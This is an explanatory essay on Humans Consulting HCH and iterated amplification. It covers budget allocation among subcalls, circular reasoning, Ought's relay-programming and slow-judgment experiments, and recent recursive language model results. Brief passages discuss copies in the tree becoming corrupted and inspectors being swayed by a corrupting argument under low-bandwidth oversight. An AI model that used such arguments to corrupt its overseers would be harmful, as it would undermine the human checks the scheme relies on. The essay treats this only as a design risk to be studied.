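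*Paul's research agenda FAQ* adds that a goal passed down through a hundred assistants would be badly distorted by default. Christiano therefore wants each assistant to be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and to ask for clarification when it isn't sure. He thinks this caution, which he calls corrigibility, is simple enough to teach and tends to reinforce itself, since a cautious agent wants to learn more ways it could be wrong. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about his approach if this were false.

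In the YouTube case, a cautious worker who suspected that views were being counted three times would ask whether anyone wanted that. But if his whole task is to add up three columns of numbers, he has no reason to suspect that they contain the same views.

### Looking at the whole tree

Ought worried that the computation as a whole could go wrong even if each person did their best with the fragment they saw and made no obvious mistake. It proposed a command that turns the entire tree of questions, notes and answers into data that a node can inspect. The node can then create new nodes to investigate that data, for example to find out whether different branches have counted the same views.

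The record can also include the questions above a node. The worker adding up views could then see that the original goal was revenue, without asking anyone. In cousin_it's tree, someone on the bottom level has nine workspaces above them. If each contains 300 words, reading them all takes about eleven minutes. That is a small part of a one-day budget, but most of a fifteen-minute budget and far more time than a one-minute node has.

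Other research supports looking at the reasoning as well as the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that adding voters doesn't keep making a vote more reliable when their errors stay correlated, and proposes examining the structure and validity of their reasoning. This can help when a wrong answer is popular but the reasoning behind it has a visibly bad step.

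Ought also considered letting people repair mistakes after an answer has gone out. Every workspace stays open, and later workers can make small improvements to it. If someone corrects an answer, the system marks the workspace that used it as out of date. Another worker then revises that workspace, and the correction gradually moves up the tree. This makes a single careless visit less damaging, but somebody still has to notice the mistake.

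Noticing the problem may require the tree to reason well about large computations, which is the ability it lacks. Nobody can read the record of a billion workspaces, so each inspector again sees only a fragment. Ought recognised this as a bootstrapping problem. A tree with that ability could use it to repair its own reasoning, but it may need to repair its reasoning before it can gain the ability.

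Inspection is also in tension with low-bandwidth oversight, because an inspector who opens a workspace to find out why a copy became corrupted may read the argument that corrupted that copy.

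## How should a node divide its budget among subcalls?

Second opinions, votes and inspections all use nodes, and a real tree has a limited number of nodes. Ought hoped for a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough to reach that quality. Stating this guarantee precisely requires first saying how a tree behaves when its call budget, n, is finite.

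### Counting down or sharing out

The simplest rule is a countdown. Hugh starts with a number, each copy he consults gets that number minus one, and a copy who gets 1 has to answer alone. If Hugh starts with 15 and everyone above the bottom level asks two questions, the tree has 15 levels, each with twice as many nodes as the one above, for a total of 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 nodes.

Under a sharing rule, each person's budget of calls has to cover them and everyone below them. If Hugh's budget is 15 calls, he counts as one of them and has 14 to give away. If he and his copies always divide their remaining calls equally between two questions, the budget per person is 15 at the top level, then 7, 3 and 1, and the tree has 15 nodes on four levels.

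A node doesn't have to divide its budget equally. Hugh could give all 14 calls to one copy, who keeps one and passes on 13, and so on. This makes a chain of 15 people, each continuing from the last one's notes. Or he could ask 14 copies one small question each, but then none of them could consult anyone.

| Rule and shape | Levels | Nodes | Total time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown from 15, two subcalls each | 15 | 32,767 | about 8,192 hours |
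| Sharing 15, divided equally in two | 4 | 15 | 3.75 hours |
| Sharing 15, all to one copy each time | 15 | 15 | 3.75 hours |
| Sharing 15, one call each to 14 copies | 2 | 15 | 3.75 hours |

A budget of 15 can mean half a day's work under sharing or four years' work under the countdown. Raising the budget to 16 would add 15 minutes under sharing and 8,192 hours under the countdown. The countdown also doesn't limit how many questions each person asks. If everyone asked ten instead of two, a tree with a budget of 15 would have about 111 trillion nodes.

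That makes the countdown a bad way to organise real people, but it describes iterated amplification fairly well. The fifteenth model corresponds to a countdown from 15. Nobody has to run all 32,767 nodes, because Hugh only consults the latest model, which answers directly. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) use multiplication as an example in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Splitting 384 × 19 into single-digit steps takes many calls, but a model trained in rounds might eventually answer it in one. They also warn that it isn't generally possible to compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. The countdown is therefore practical only to the extent that training succeeds.

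Ought describes a rule for sharing the budget. When Hugh makes a subcall, he sets the most it may use from his budget. The reply includes the amount used, and only that amount comes off Hugh's budget. When he multiplied 351 by 5019, for example, he could have allowed each of his two copies seven calls. Each copy would have used two, counting itself, so with his own call included, Hugh would have finished with ten of his 15 calls unused.

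Ought credits this rule to Christiano's ALBA code, an early program for building such trees. That seems right, although Christiano's version counts operations instead of people. The first agent might start with 10^9 operations, and it uses one for every message it sends or object it looks at. It must give part of its budget to the recipient of each message that needs a reply, and the recipient can return what is left. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, even if it can only say that it needs more.

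Opening pointers and asking questions both use budget, so a node that opens a hundred pointers reduces its budget even if it consults nobody. Follow-up messages also use budget, so in strong HCH a shared budget limits a copy's total thinking time, which t does not.

### Guessing how hard a question is

The countdown spares Hugh any decision about who gets what. Under sharing he has to make one, usually before anyone has tried the questions.

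Suppose Hugh needs answers to two questions. Each copy has a 50% chance of answering the first if he tries it, and a 10% chance of answering the second. The attempts are independent, and anyone can recognise a right answer. If Hugh sets aside seven of his 14 calls for each question, he gets both answers about 52% of the time. The best division he could fix in advance is four calls for the easy question and ten for the hard one, which raises this to 61%. If he can use calls left over from one question on the other, it rises to 71%.

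Hugh can get the 71% without knowing which question is harder. He can start with either one, let people try until someone answers it, and use the remaining attempts on the other. He succeeds whenever the two questions together need no more than 14 attempts. So a good rule for returning unused calls can help more than a good estimate of difficulty.

This works only if Hugh asks one question at a time. If he sends out both at once, the limits he sets must add up to no more than 14, and calls that come back may arrive too late to help. It also works only if he needs both answers. If he could manage without the second, he wouldn't want it to use up everything he had left. And since copies of Hugh tend to make the same mistakes, the tenth attempt at a hard question is probably worth much less than the first.

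Some recent AI systems estimate difficulty in advance. *EffGen* (2026) describes software for small language models. The software splits a task only if its complexity score reaches a threshold, and then gives each part an estimated complexity from 0 to 10. In *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025), a model lists the steps a question requires, scores its complexity, and proposes a limit on how much it will write. If the question were what share of revenue a company spent on research over three years, the steps would be to look up research spending and revenue for each year, then divide. An easy question might get a limit of 50 tokens (word fragments) and a hard one 500.

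A list of steps is good evidence when the person making it knows how to do each step, but much weaker evidence for a question like whether gravity comes from curved space, where finding the steps is most of the work.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) instead base the budget on the model's own uncertainty. They measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates or, if those aren't available, from the confidence stated in its output.

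Evans and colleagues suggest a similar approach for iterated amplification, with a fast process that answers with a single call to the model and a slow one that splits the question up and makes at most n calls. The system always runs the fast process first, then decides whether the slow one is worth the extra computation. It could learn to decide this by running both on every training problem, or it could use the fast model's confidence if that is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right.

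In a tree, this could save a lot of work. If Hugh has 100 questions and gives each one 15 calls, he needs 1,500. If he first makes one call on each and then gives 15 more to the twenty whose answers look doubtful, he needs 400. But a question whose first answer is confidently wrong never gets the extra calls, so Hugh loses the extra checking on the questions where he is easiest to fool.

Evans and colleagues proposed this as a project and reported no results. They thought adaptive budgets would probably become important as tasks got harder, since people can need anything from hours to years to develop a new idea. They also noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was strong without them. It spent a fixed proportion of its remaining match time on each move, however difficult the position. Hugh could similarly give each new question a tenth of his remaining calls. If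 he started with 1,000, the first question would get 100 and the tenth about 39, assuming no unused calls were returned. He would always have some calls in reserve, but later questions would get fewer, which is a problem if the most important question tends to come last, as it often does when each question builds on the previous answers.

### What to spend the calls on

Besides difficulty, Hugh has to judge whether a small share of the budget is enough to produce a useful answer. Suppose a city wants to know which of six tram lines to build, and he has 14 calls to allocate. He could put two people on each line and keep two calls for comparing their reports. This is sensible if two people with fifteen minutes each can make a useful forecast of passenger numbers. If they can't, he would do better to give ten calls to one copy to work out a forecasting method, then try that method on the most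 promising lines.

Hugh might suspect that passenger numbers are the wrong thing to forecast but not know what to ask instead. He could then write down his thoughts so far and hand all 14 calls to a successor. The successor has to spend part of his fifteen minutes reading the notes, so this is wasteful if Hugh already knows how to divide the problem. Otherwise it's probably the best use of the calls, because a bad division wastes every call below it.

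Hugh also has to decide how much of his budget to keep for checking. He could have three copies answer the same question with four calls each, but each would have much less to work with than a single copy with all twelve. It often makes sense to wait for the first forecasts before choosing which to check, because a small mistake could change the answer if it affects one of the top two tram lines, but not if it affects a line that comes last by a wide margin. Ought similarly suggested saving work by putting off subtasks until someone needs their results.

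Hugh could ask a copy how to divide the budget. In Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote that the most natural approach in the long run is to let the question-answering system itself decide how to allocate work. He expected this kind of reasoning about reasoning to be critical to both the promise and the challenge of the whole idea. Such planning suits large trees much better than small ones. With 14 calls, one question about allocation uses 7% of the budget, and the copy who answers it knows no more than Hugh did. With a million calls, Hugh could use a thousand on small trials of several approaches and still have 99.9% left.

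### Starting small and adding more

Ought's best guess for trees whose workspaces stay open was to give each new question a small share of the budget and increase that share later. An increase marks the workspace as out of date, so that someone comes back to it and uses the extra calls. The workspace can also give back unneeded calls.

Suppose a question needs 11 calls, but nobody knows this. Hugh allows one call, then doubles the limit after each failed attempt, to two, four, eight and sixteen. If every attempt starts from scratch, the first four waste 15 calls and the last uses 11, for a total of 26. Doubling the limit always uses fewer than three times as many calls as the question needs. If each attempt can continue from the previous one's notes, the total is 11 calls plus whatever it takes to reread the notes.

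A question that nobody can answer would use up the whole budget, so Hugh needs to know when to stop and to recognize when an attempt has failed. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver suggested that a copy could reply that he didn't know how to make progress. That is more useful than a guess, because Hugh can then decide whether to add calls or ask something else.

Ramp Labs, a research group at the finance company Ramp, tested coding agents under a comparable rule. Each task started with 50,000 tokens, and an agent that used them up needed approval to continue. Without approval, the task ended incomplete. This leaves the difficult decision to the approver, who has to judge from unfinished work whether more work would finish the task.

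A tree with open workspaces also needs a way to choose which one to work on next, because several may need attention at once and each person sees only their own. Ought thought cycling through them all might be enough in theory, but in practice the order could make a big difference to how much work the tree needs.

It's also unclear when someone should give calls back. Participants in Ought's experiments wondered whether to use all the time available for their question or return what they couldn't use well, and they hadn't settled on a norm. Shared goals don't solve this, because a copy can usually think of something slightly useful to do with five more calls and can't see that a copy in another branch needs them badly. Hugh could tell each copy roughly what calls are worth elsewhere, for example by asking copies to return any call that wouldn't make a right answer at least 1% more likely,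 but he would have to guess that figure too.

### A circle with a wrong answer at the end

Whichever rule a tree follows, the budget shrinks with each subcall, so every chain of subcalls ends. The answer can still be wrong, and a larger budget may not help.

A commenter gave a simple example in the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, a proposal to train one AI model to predict what a person would believe after hearing another model's arguments. A person with a budget of 3 gets the question "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a copy, who has a budget of 2, for 2 × 100. That copy asks a third person, who has a budget of 1, for 100 + 100. The third person can't consult anyone and wrongly answers 150, and the other two pass this answer on.

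(The budgets of 3, 2 and 1 fit either rule, since the countdown and sharing are the same when each person asks one question and passes on everything they have.)

The sum 100 + 100 stands for a question that is too hard for one node. Both steps are correct, because 100 + 100 equals 2 × 100. But if people keep splitting the question this way, a budget of a million gives the same answer as a budget of 3, after 999,997 more people have passed the question along.

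If a person asked for 100 + 100 passes the question on as 2 × 100, and the person asked for 2 × 100 passes it on as 100 + 100, then without a budget any number could be the answer, as long as both questions get the same one. Capping the number of nodes ends the loop, but the answer is then determined by the last person called, who has no time, no help and no idea that the whole tree depends on them.

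Circular reasoning can also make a check useless. In another example from the same thread, a model uses its answer that 8 − 5 = 2 to support its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and uses the claim to support the answer. If Hugh spends calls on checking the sum by subtraction, the two results will agree even though both are wrong.

The problem disappears if each question is smaller than the one it came from. Kennaway had proposed much the same rule for HCH, that Hugh should consult the machine only about questions that are smaller "in some well-ordered sense", meaning that a chain of ever-smaller questions must eventually end. For multiplication, size can be measured by the number of digits. But as the commenter pointed out, it's generally unclear what the simpler case is. For example, asking why a strike happened may lead to asking what the workers believed, which may lead back to the strike.

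*EffGen* does not allow any part of a plan to depend, even indirectly, on its own result. This works when one planner can see the entire plan. In an HCH tree, each person plans only their own piece, so three plans that are each sensible on their own can still form a circular dependency.

Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down the whole list of questions that led to the current one. This is a good precaution and takes fairly little time. Reading 15 questions of ten words each takes less than 40 seconds, which is a small part of a fifteen-minute budget but most of a one-minute budget. The third person would see "100 + 100" at the top of the list and realise that the question had come back. They might still miss a loop in which the wording changes each time.

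Another participant in the thread proposed a remedy for debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debaters would have to give up points each time they wanted to examine a claim more deeply, and the judge wouldn't trust a disputed claim unless one of them did so and settled it. A debater who kept giving up points on circular arguments would lose. Someone objected that this might punish the honest debater for exposing the circularity. The participant replied that the honest debater could offer another answer and decline to give up points.

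HCH could borrow the idea that an unsupported claim counts for nothing, even though it has no opponents or scores. If the third person says "I don't know, and I can't ask anyone", the people above them pass that reply up the tree instead of 150, so the person at the top knows they still don't have an answer.

### Should a node see its remaining budget?

Kennaway asked whether the Hugh at the bottom of the tree knows he is at the bottom, and how he could act differently from the Hugh above him. Identical people who get identical questions will respond identically, so something has to distinguish them, and the remaining budget can do this. Workers in Ought's chains already use a similar number to decide whether to explore or finish.

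Showing a node its budget has drawbacks. Under low-bandwidth oversight, the budget counts as part of the node's limited input. If there are 10^8 possible questions and the budget can be any number up to 10^9, a node could face 10^17 different inputs. Christiano was comfortable with 10^8 but unsure about 10^17. Exact budgets also make it harder to save work by reusing answers, which Ought proposed for cases where a person has seen the same workspace before. "What is 3 × 5019?" with 412 calls left is a different workspace from the same question with 411.

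A rough label, such as "none", "a few" or "plenty", would avoid most of this. Using three labels only triples the number of inputs, and probably gives Hugh most of the information he needs. He could divide his budget without seeing the number by assigning half to one question and a quarter to another, and a program could calculate the amounts. He could also have a pointer to the exact figure for the rare cases in which he needs it.

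The label "none" matters most, since a copy who sees it knows that he'll get no help from copies below him and that he should say how unsure he is.

### More time near the top

Ought's web app Mosaic gave each workspace a budget of time instead of calls. A person could spend the time on their own thinking or pass some of it to subquestions. This lets the time per node vary with the question. But by itself, it would let Hugh keep all 3.75 hours of a 15-node budget and think alone, so a tree that is supposed to limit individual thinking also needs a maximum for each person. Ought made one deliberate exception for participants it called oracles, who had unlimited budgets and full background information. They directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works.

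The time could also vary by level. People near the top have the hardest jobs, and their mistakes do the most damage. In cousin_it's tree, the top five levels contain 11,111 of the 1.1 billion nodes, so giving each person there a hundred days instead of one would increase the total labour by only 0.1%. The extra labour alone doesn't seem like a good reason to limit them to the same one day as people on the bottom level.

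It's less obvious that the bottom level can manage with less time. It contains 90% of the people, so cutting their time from a day to half a day would save 45% of the labour. But they are the only ones who can't delegate anything they find too long or difficult, and in a circle like the one above, the whole answer comes from them.

Safety is a stronger argument against long visits at the top. If the risk of corruption is one in a million for a day and grows with the square of the time, it reaches 1% for a hundred days. On average, about 111 of those 11,111 people would then become corrupted, and there would be a 1% chance that the person at the very top, whose answer nobody else in the tree checks, was one of them. If the risk only grows in proportion to time, the expected number is about one. Having so few people on long visits would help, because outside reviewers could closely follow the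 work of a few people at the very top but never that of a billion.

The saving also largely disappears in iterated amplification, where the top level is a round of training rather than a single person. Each round needs many examples of Hugh working with the previous model. If a round needs 10,000 examples, it takes 2,500 hours of Hugh's time at fifteen minutes per example and 80,000 hours at eight hours per example, whether it is the first round or the last.

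## What have experiments with short time limits found?

No published experiment seems to have given the people in an HCH tree a minute each, then fifteen minutes, then a day, and compared the answers. In 2018, researchers tested parts of HCH with people, who mostly worked for ten minutes or less at a time. Later experiments have used language models instead, which are much easier to copy and, unlike people, keep no memory between calls.

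### Ten minutes each to write a program

From September to November 2018, Ought tried out its chain of workers on programmers, with ten minutes each instead of fifteen.

The game, called relay programming, used puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a computer program. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then someone who had seen none of this took over. The chain continued until a player found the answer the website accepted.

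The programmer who invented the game gave the example of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. For instance, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The programmer didn't expect to get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident of solving the problem in five hours. The program is only a few lines long once someone thinks of sorting the digits of every cube, because cubes made of the same digits then look the same. One player could explain this idea in a sentence and the next could write the code, but someone has to think of it within their ten minutes.

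The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. At the middle of that range, one person could have solved all 40 in about 37 hours.

The relay's poor result may partly reflect how few turns each problem got. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems got five turns or fewer. Many chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished, and a nearly finished program counted as a failure. On one problem, after 13 attempts, the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. The organisers didn't time anyone working alone, so they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than a single programmer.

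The individual chains are more informative than the total. On the problem Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and had the right answer after three attempts. On another problem, seven people made steady progress on difficult mathematics but didn't finish it.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, and a pandigital number contains all ten digits. The players made a lot of progress, but one line of their code failed to record the first digit of each number, and nobody fixed it. The organisers thought the program had become too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

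However, the only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210. A player assigned only to run the program on ten-digit numbers should have seen within a couple of minutes that it missed this one. So the chain may have failed because nobody thought to assign this small task, rather than because the task was too big.

The time spent reading earlier notes was a serious problem. One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. At 300 words a page, that takes more than twelve minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task. For example, on a problem about prime numbers, someone had worked out that they needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

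Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. They invented these habits as they went along, and most players took part only a few times.

### The argument over the relay

Before anyone had played, one alignment researcher predicted that a relay would take at least fifty times as long as one person to solve the puzzle about cubes, turning five hours of work into more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. The researcher expected that no relay would ever solve it unless one player could do the whole puzzle in ten minutes. The researcher thought a 45-minute problem was much more manageable, although even then the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer from the question alone. The researcher later said that thirty-minute turns would have justified more optimism, even on somewhat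 harder problems.

In 2022, a critic of HCH used the relay as evidence that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. The critic had heard from one player that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a few minutes. The critic thought anyone who has worked at a company should expect this.

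The story is second-hand and leaves out chains like Prize Strings, but it fits with the ten-page documents. If it is accurate, it also matters for HCH because everyone in an HCH tree is Hugh, so the tree can't rely on a brilliant player eventually turning up, as a relay of different people can. The critic didn't discuss this.

Several people replied that HCH differs from a company in ways that should help. One said that economists blame many of organisations' inefficiencies on conflicts of interest among their members, and that the interests of copies of one person conflict much less. The critic answered that start-ups of about twenty people, who mostly wanted the same thing, also had plenty of trouble coordinating.

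The researcher who had made the prediction replied that copies can share a carefully practised method, because a tree only has to train Hugh once, while a company has to train every employee. The critic accepted this, but said that if so much depends on it, supporters of HCH should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. That seems right. The relay was not such a test, because its players had hardly any practice.

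Another commenter, who had designed hardware in teams of about ten, doubted that practice would be enough. Team members constantly had to explain things to each other, until everyone understood much of the project. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't have thought of that. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

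A more optimistic commenter guessed, from a handful of projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people work ten times as fast as one. At that rate, finishing a hundred-hour job in one hour would take 10,000 people and a hundred times as much labour, which a large tree could supply. But the people on those projects presumably worked on them for much longer than an hour, so the guess is weak evidence about people who start with no knowledge of the job and work for only ten minutes.

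The critic agreed that some work divides well, such as production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products, and was more hopeful about mathematics. But the critic objected that HCH needs nearly everything to divide well, because a single part that people can't split could spoil the result. The person who led the relay later said it hadn't been very informative about this larger question, since the poor results might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay does give some reason to think that ten minutes is too short when people have no practised method and each of them has to understand the whole problem.

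### Quick and slow answers to the same question

Another project from 2018, described in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), used two tasks to measure how much one person's answer improves with time. In the estimation task, people judged, without looking anything up, whether a statement such as "the driving distance in miles between London and Amsterdam is less than 371" was true. In the political task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists, and could search the web. The researchers treated professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the right answers.

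People gave the probability that each statement was true. For the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, then 60 more seconds to change it, then another 180. For the political task, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave roughly 25,000 judgments, about 18,600 of them in the estimation task.

The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They don't give a single figure for the improvement, but readers can work out how good the slow answers were from the reported results on how well various computer models predicted them.

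They scored predictions by squared error, the square of the gap between a prediction and the actual value. One of their models predicted that everyone would be certain of the right answer, so its error equals that of the slow answers themselves, which was 0.216 for estimation and 0.242 for politics. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so even with several minutes people did only slightly better.

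Overconfidence was part of the problem. People's slow answers were typically about 37 percentage points from 50%. Well-calibrated answers that confident would have had a squared error of about 0.11.

Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* gives clearer figures from an earlier pilot with different time limits. From the shortest limit to the longest, accuracy rose from 59% (5 seconds) to 79% (320 seconds) on estimation, and from 56% (20 seconds) to 65% (nine minutes) on political claims. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half the statements were true.

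These percentages seem to come from averaging different people's answers to each question, so individuals may have gained less. About eleven people answered each estimation question. If their combined five-second guesses were right only 59% of the time, adding more quick guesses probably wouldn't have matched what people achieved in five minutes.

More time also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On political claims, squared error tended to rise as people had longer to think, even though they were right slightly more often. This would matter in a tree because Hugh has to decide how far to trust a reply. A copy with nine minutes might send him a somewhat better answer, but with far too much confidence in it.

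Most people used far less than the full time, so the experiments may understate what people could do in nine minutes of hard work. Evans and his collaborators also planned the tasks as training data for machine learning rather than as a test of HCH. Participants could not pass part of a question to someone else.

Estimation questions often split very well. One was whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. One copy could work out that 2,400 quarters weigh about 30 pounds, while another estimates Canada's area at 3.9 million square miles. Hugh multiplies the two, gets about 117 million, and answers yes. The experiments don't show whether three people with 30 seconds each do this better than one person with 90 seconds.

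These experiments bear on how to spend human time when training a model. In the pilot, Evans found that for the same total cost, a mixture of quick and slower judgments was more useful than a set made up mostly of the quickest ones. In the later study, Evans and colleagues removed all but about 3% of the slow judgments from the training data, and their best model kept around two-thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50%. So quick judgments can replace many slow ones when the two are similar. In this study they were too similar, which was one reason the researchers considered their data a poor testing ground.

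### A million very short calls

Language models make it possible to test much longer chains. The clearest success is the system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi one move at a time. In earlier research, models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve puzzles with five or six disks (31 and 63 moves), but almost never many more. Meyerson and colleagues think this happens because a model becomes less reliable as its own earlier work accumulates in its context. When each call made a single move, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks.

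This result supports the claim that very short visits can add up to a very long piece of work, even one that a single long run could not complete. But this task made the notes unusually easy to write, since the position of the disks and the previous move contain all the information needed for the next call. With at least three votes per move, the system had to read the strategy more than three million times, which was practical only because the instructions were short and never got longer.

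The researchers also noticed that answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. They therefore set a limit of 750 tokens, threw away any answer that exceeded it or had the wrong format, and asked again. This helped mainly with moves that several calls were likely to get wrong in the same way. (Some moves remained difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting.)

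Choosing a move takes few words, so a model that wrote 700 tokens had probably already become confused and was repeating the same reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking longer made the model worse. A time limit can similarly help detect when a copy of Hugh is stuck on a simple task. If he has spent ten minutes on 3 × 5019, someone else should try. The limit is a less reliable sign on a harder task, such as working out why a proof fails, because after ten minutes he may be close to the answer.

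Meyerson and colleagues also tried a preliminary version of a more general system that didn't need a ready-made strategy. Some calls proposed ways to split a task in two, and others voted on the proposals. The results on multiplying long numbers were promising, but people have known how to split up multiplication for centuries. They leave open whether some important problems have no such small steps, or have steps that would take too much computation to find.

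### Models that choose their own subcalls

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to testing a tree. Its system stores a long input and shows the model only the input's length and beginning. The model can then write code to open parts of the input, search it, or call a model on any piece, so the system has both pointers and subcalls. Unlike a node with a short budget, though, the model at the top keeps a record of all its steps.

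In one test, answering each question required several documents from a collection of a thousand, which totaled at least six million tokens. With GPT-5, a system that read the documents in order and wrote a summary whenever it ran out of room, much like a chain of workers leaving notes, answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. The recursive system answered 91.3% correctly. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the summarizing system scored 38.0% and the recursive system scored 44.7%.

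Most of this improvement came without subcalls. A version that could open parts of the input but couldn't call another model scored 88.0% with GPT-5 and 46.0% with Qwen3-Coder. Being able to go back to the original documents apparently helped much more than subcalls did. The comparison puts the notes at a slight disadvantage, because a much smaller model wrote them in the GPT-5 test.

Subcalls mattered more when the model had to search a text for all pairs of entries that met some condition. The text was 32,000 tokens long, which GPT-5 could easily take in at once, yet GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With pointers and no subcalls it scored 43.9. One level of subcalls raised this to 58.0 and three levels to 76.0.

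A three-level run cost 39 cents on average, and a single call cost 16 cents. Spending about the same money on two single calls would hardly have helped, because single calls scored close to zero. On this task, then, a tree of separate calls clearly beat one long reading at a similar price. But comparing pairs is ideal work for a tree, because each node needs only two entries at a time.

On a task that involved labelling nearly every line of a text and combining the results, one level of subcalls raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 56, at about three times the cost. Zhang and colleagues don't report what three separate attempts by GPT-5 would have scored for the same money, so it's unclear whether the subcalls were worth the extra cost.

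Adding levels could also lower accuracy. Qwen3-Coder answered 66% of questions about computer code correctly without subcalls, 56% with one level and 44% with three. It often made mistakes in the code that issued its subcalls, and the helpers it called made the same mistakes when they could make subcalls too. A deep tree needs nodes that are good at delegating, which is a separate skill from answering questions.

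The most revealing results come from long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 in three ways: alone, with subcalls that it planned itself, and with subcalls plus human hints on how to split up the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each case.

| Subject | Alone | Own subcalls | Subcalls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
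| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it planned its own subcalls than when it worked alone, but with hints it did better than it had alone. This is strong evidence that a tree of capable nodes can still fail because none of them can work out how to divide the problem. The large gains in logic and chess are weaker evidence about subcalls, because the system could also run code, which is very useful for checking moves and rules.

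The results also give some support to the view that the relay players needed a practised method. On the line-labelling task, GPT-5 made better first attempts at splitting the problem and scored higher when it was shown examples of how the system had handled other tasks, even unrelated ones. Training a small model on 1,000 such examples from unrelated tasks raised its scores by a median of 28%. Hugh could presumably learn to delegate too, but the model learned from successful runs, and there are none to learn from for original science because nobody has yet run a tree that does it.

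More recent research builds the tree into the way a model generates text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a paper from March 2026, a model pauses when it makes a call, and a new copy starts with only the question. When the copy answers, the first one continues where it stopped. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which the model reads only the part of the record that belongs to the current copy. This is very close to a version of HCH in which the time a person spends waiting for an answer doesn't count against their budget. Testing short budgets would also require a cap on how much each copy may write.

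### When a single model thinks for longer

Some experiments do impose such a cap, but on one model working alone. *s1* (2025) measures accuracy against the number of tokens a model may use for thinking. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model reached 57% accuracy with about 7,300 tokens. More thinking helped until the gains levelled off or the model reached its limit on how much text it could handle.

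Levelling off is a good sign for short budgets, since each node then loses little by stopping early. But whether results level off depends on the question. A competition problem has a fairly short solution, and a model that can't find it in 7,000 tokens may not know the right trick. A physicist who has a day to work on a problem might still do better with a week.

There is also evidence that repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes beat much larger ones when both get the same amount of computation. This is encouraging for a tree of weaker nodes, but independent attempts at a whole problem don't require splitting it up or leaving notes. A closer test would fix the total tokens and compare 1,000 calls of 1,000 tokens with ten calls of 100,000, on problems whose steps aren't given in advance.

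Longer thinking can even make a model less accurate, as it does on the tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Earlier research had found that larger models sometimes use their extra capacity badly, for example by relying on misleading clues, and the paper looks for a similar effect from extra thinking. Its tasks were designed to show the effect, so the results prove that it exists but don't measure how common it is.

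Hugh might also talk himself into a bad answer that he would have rejected after a minute. The people who became more confident about political claims as their squared error rose had a mild version of this problem. But we can't convert tokens into minutes, and a person who gets stuck can go for a walk, sleep on it or ask a friend. So we can't use the length at which a model's answers start to get worse to decide when Hugh should stop.
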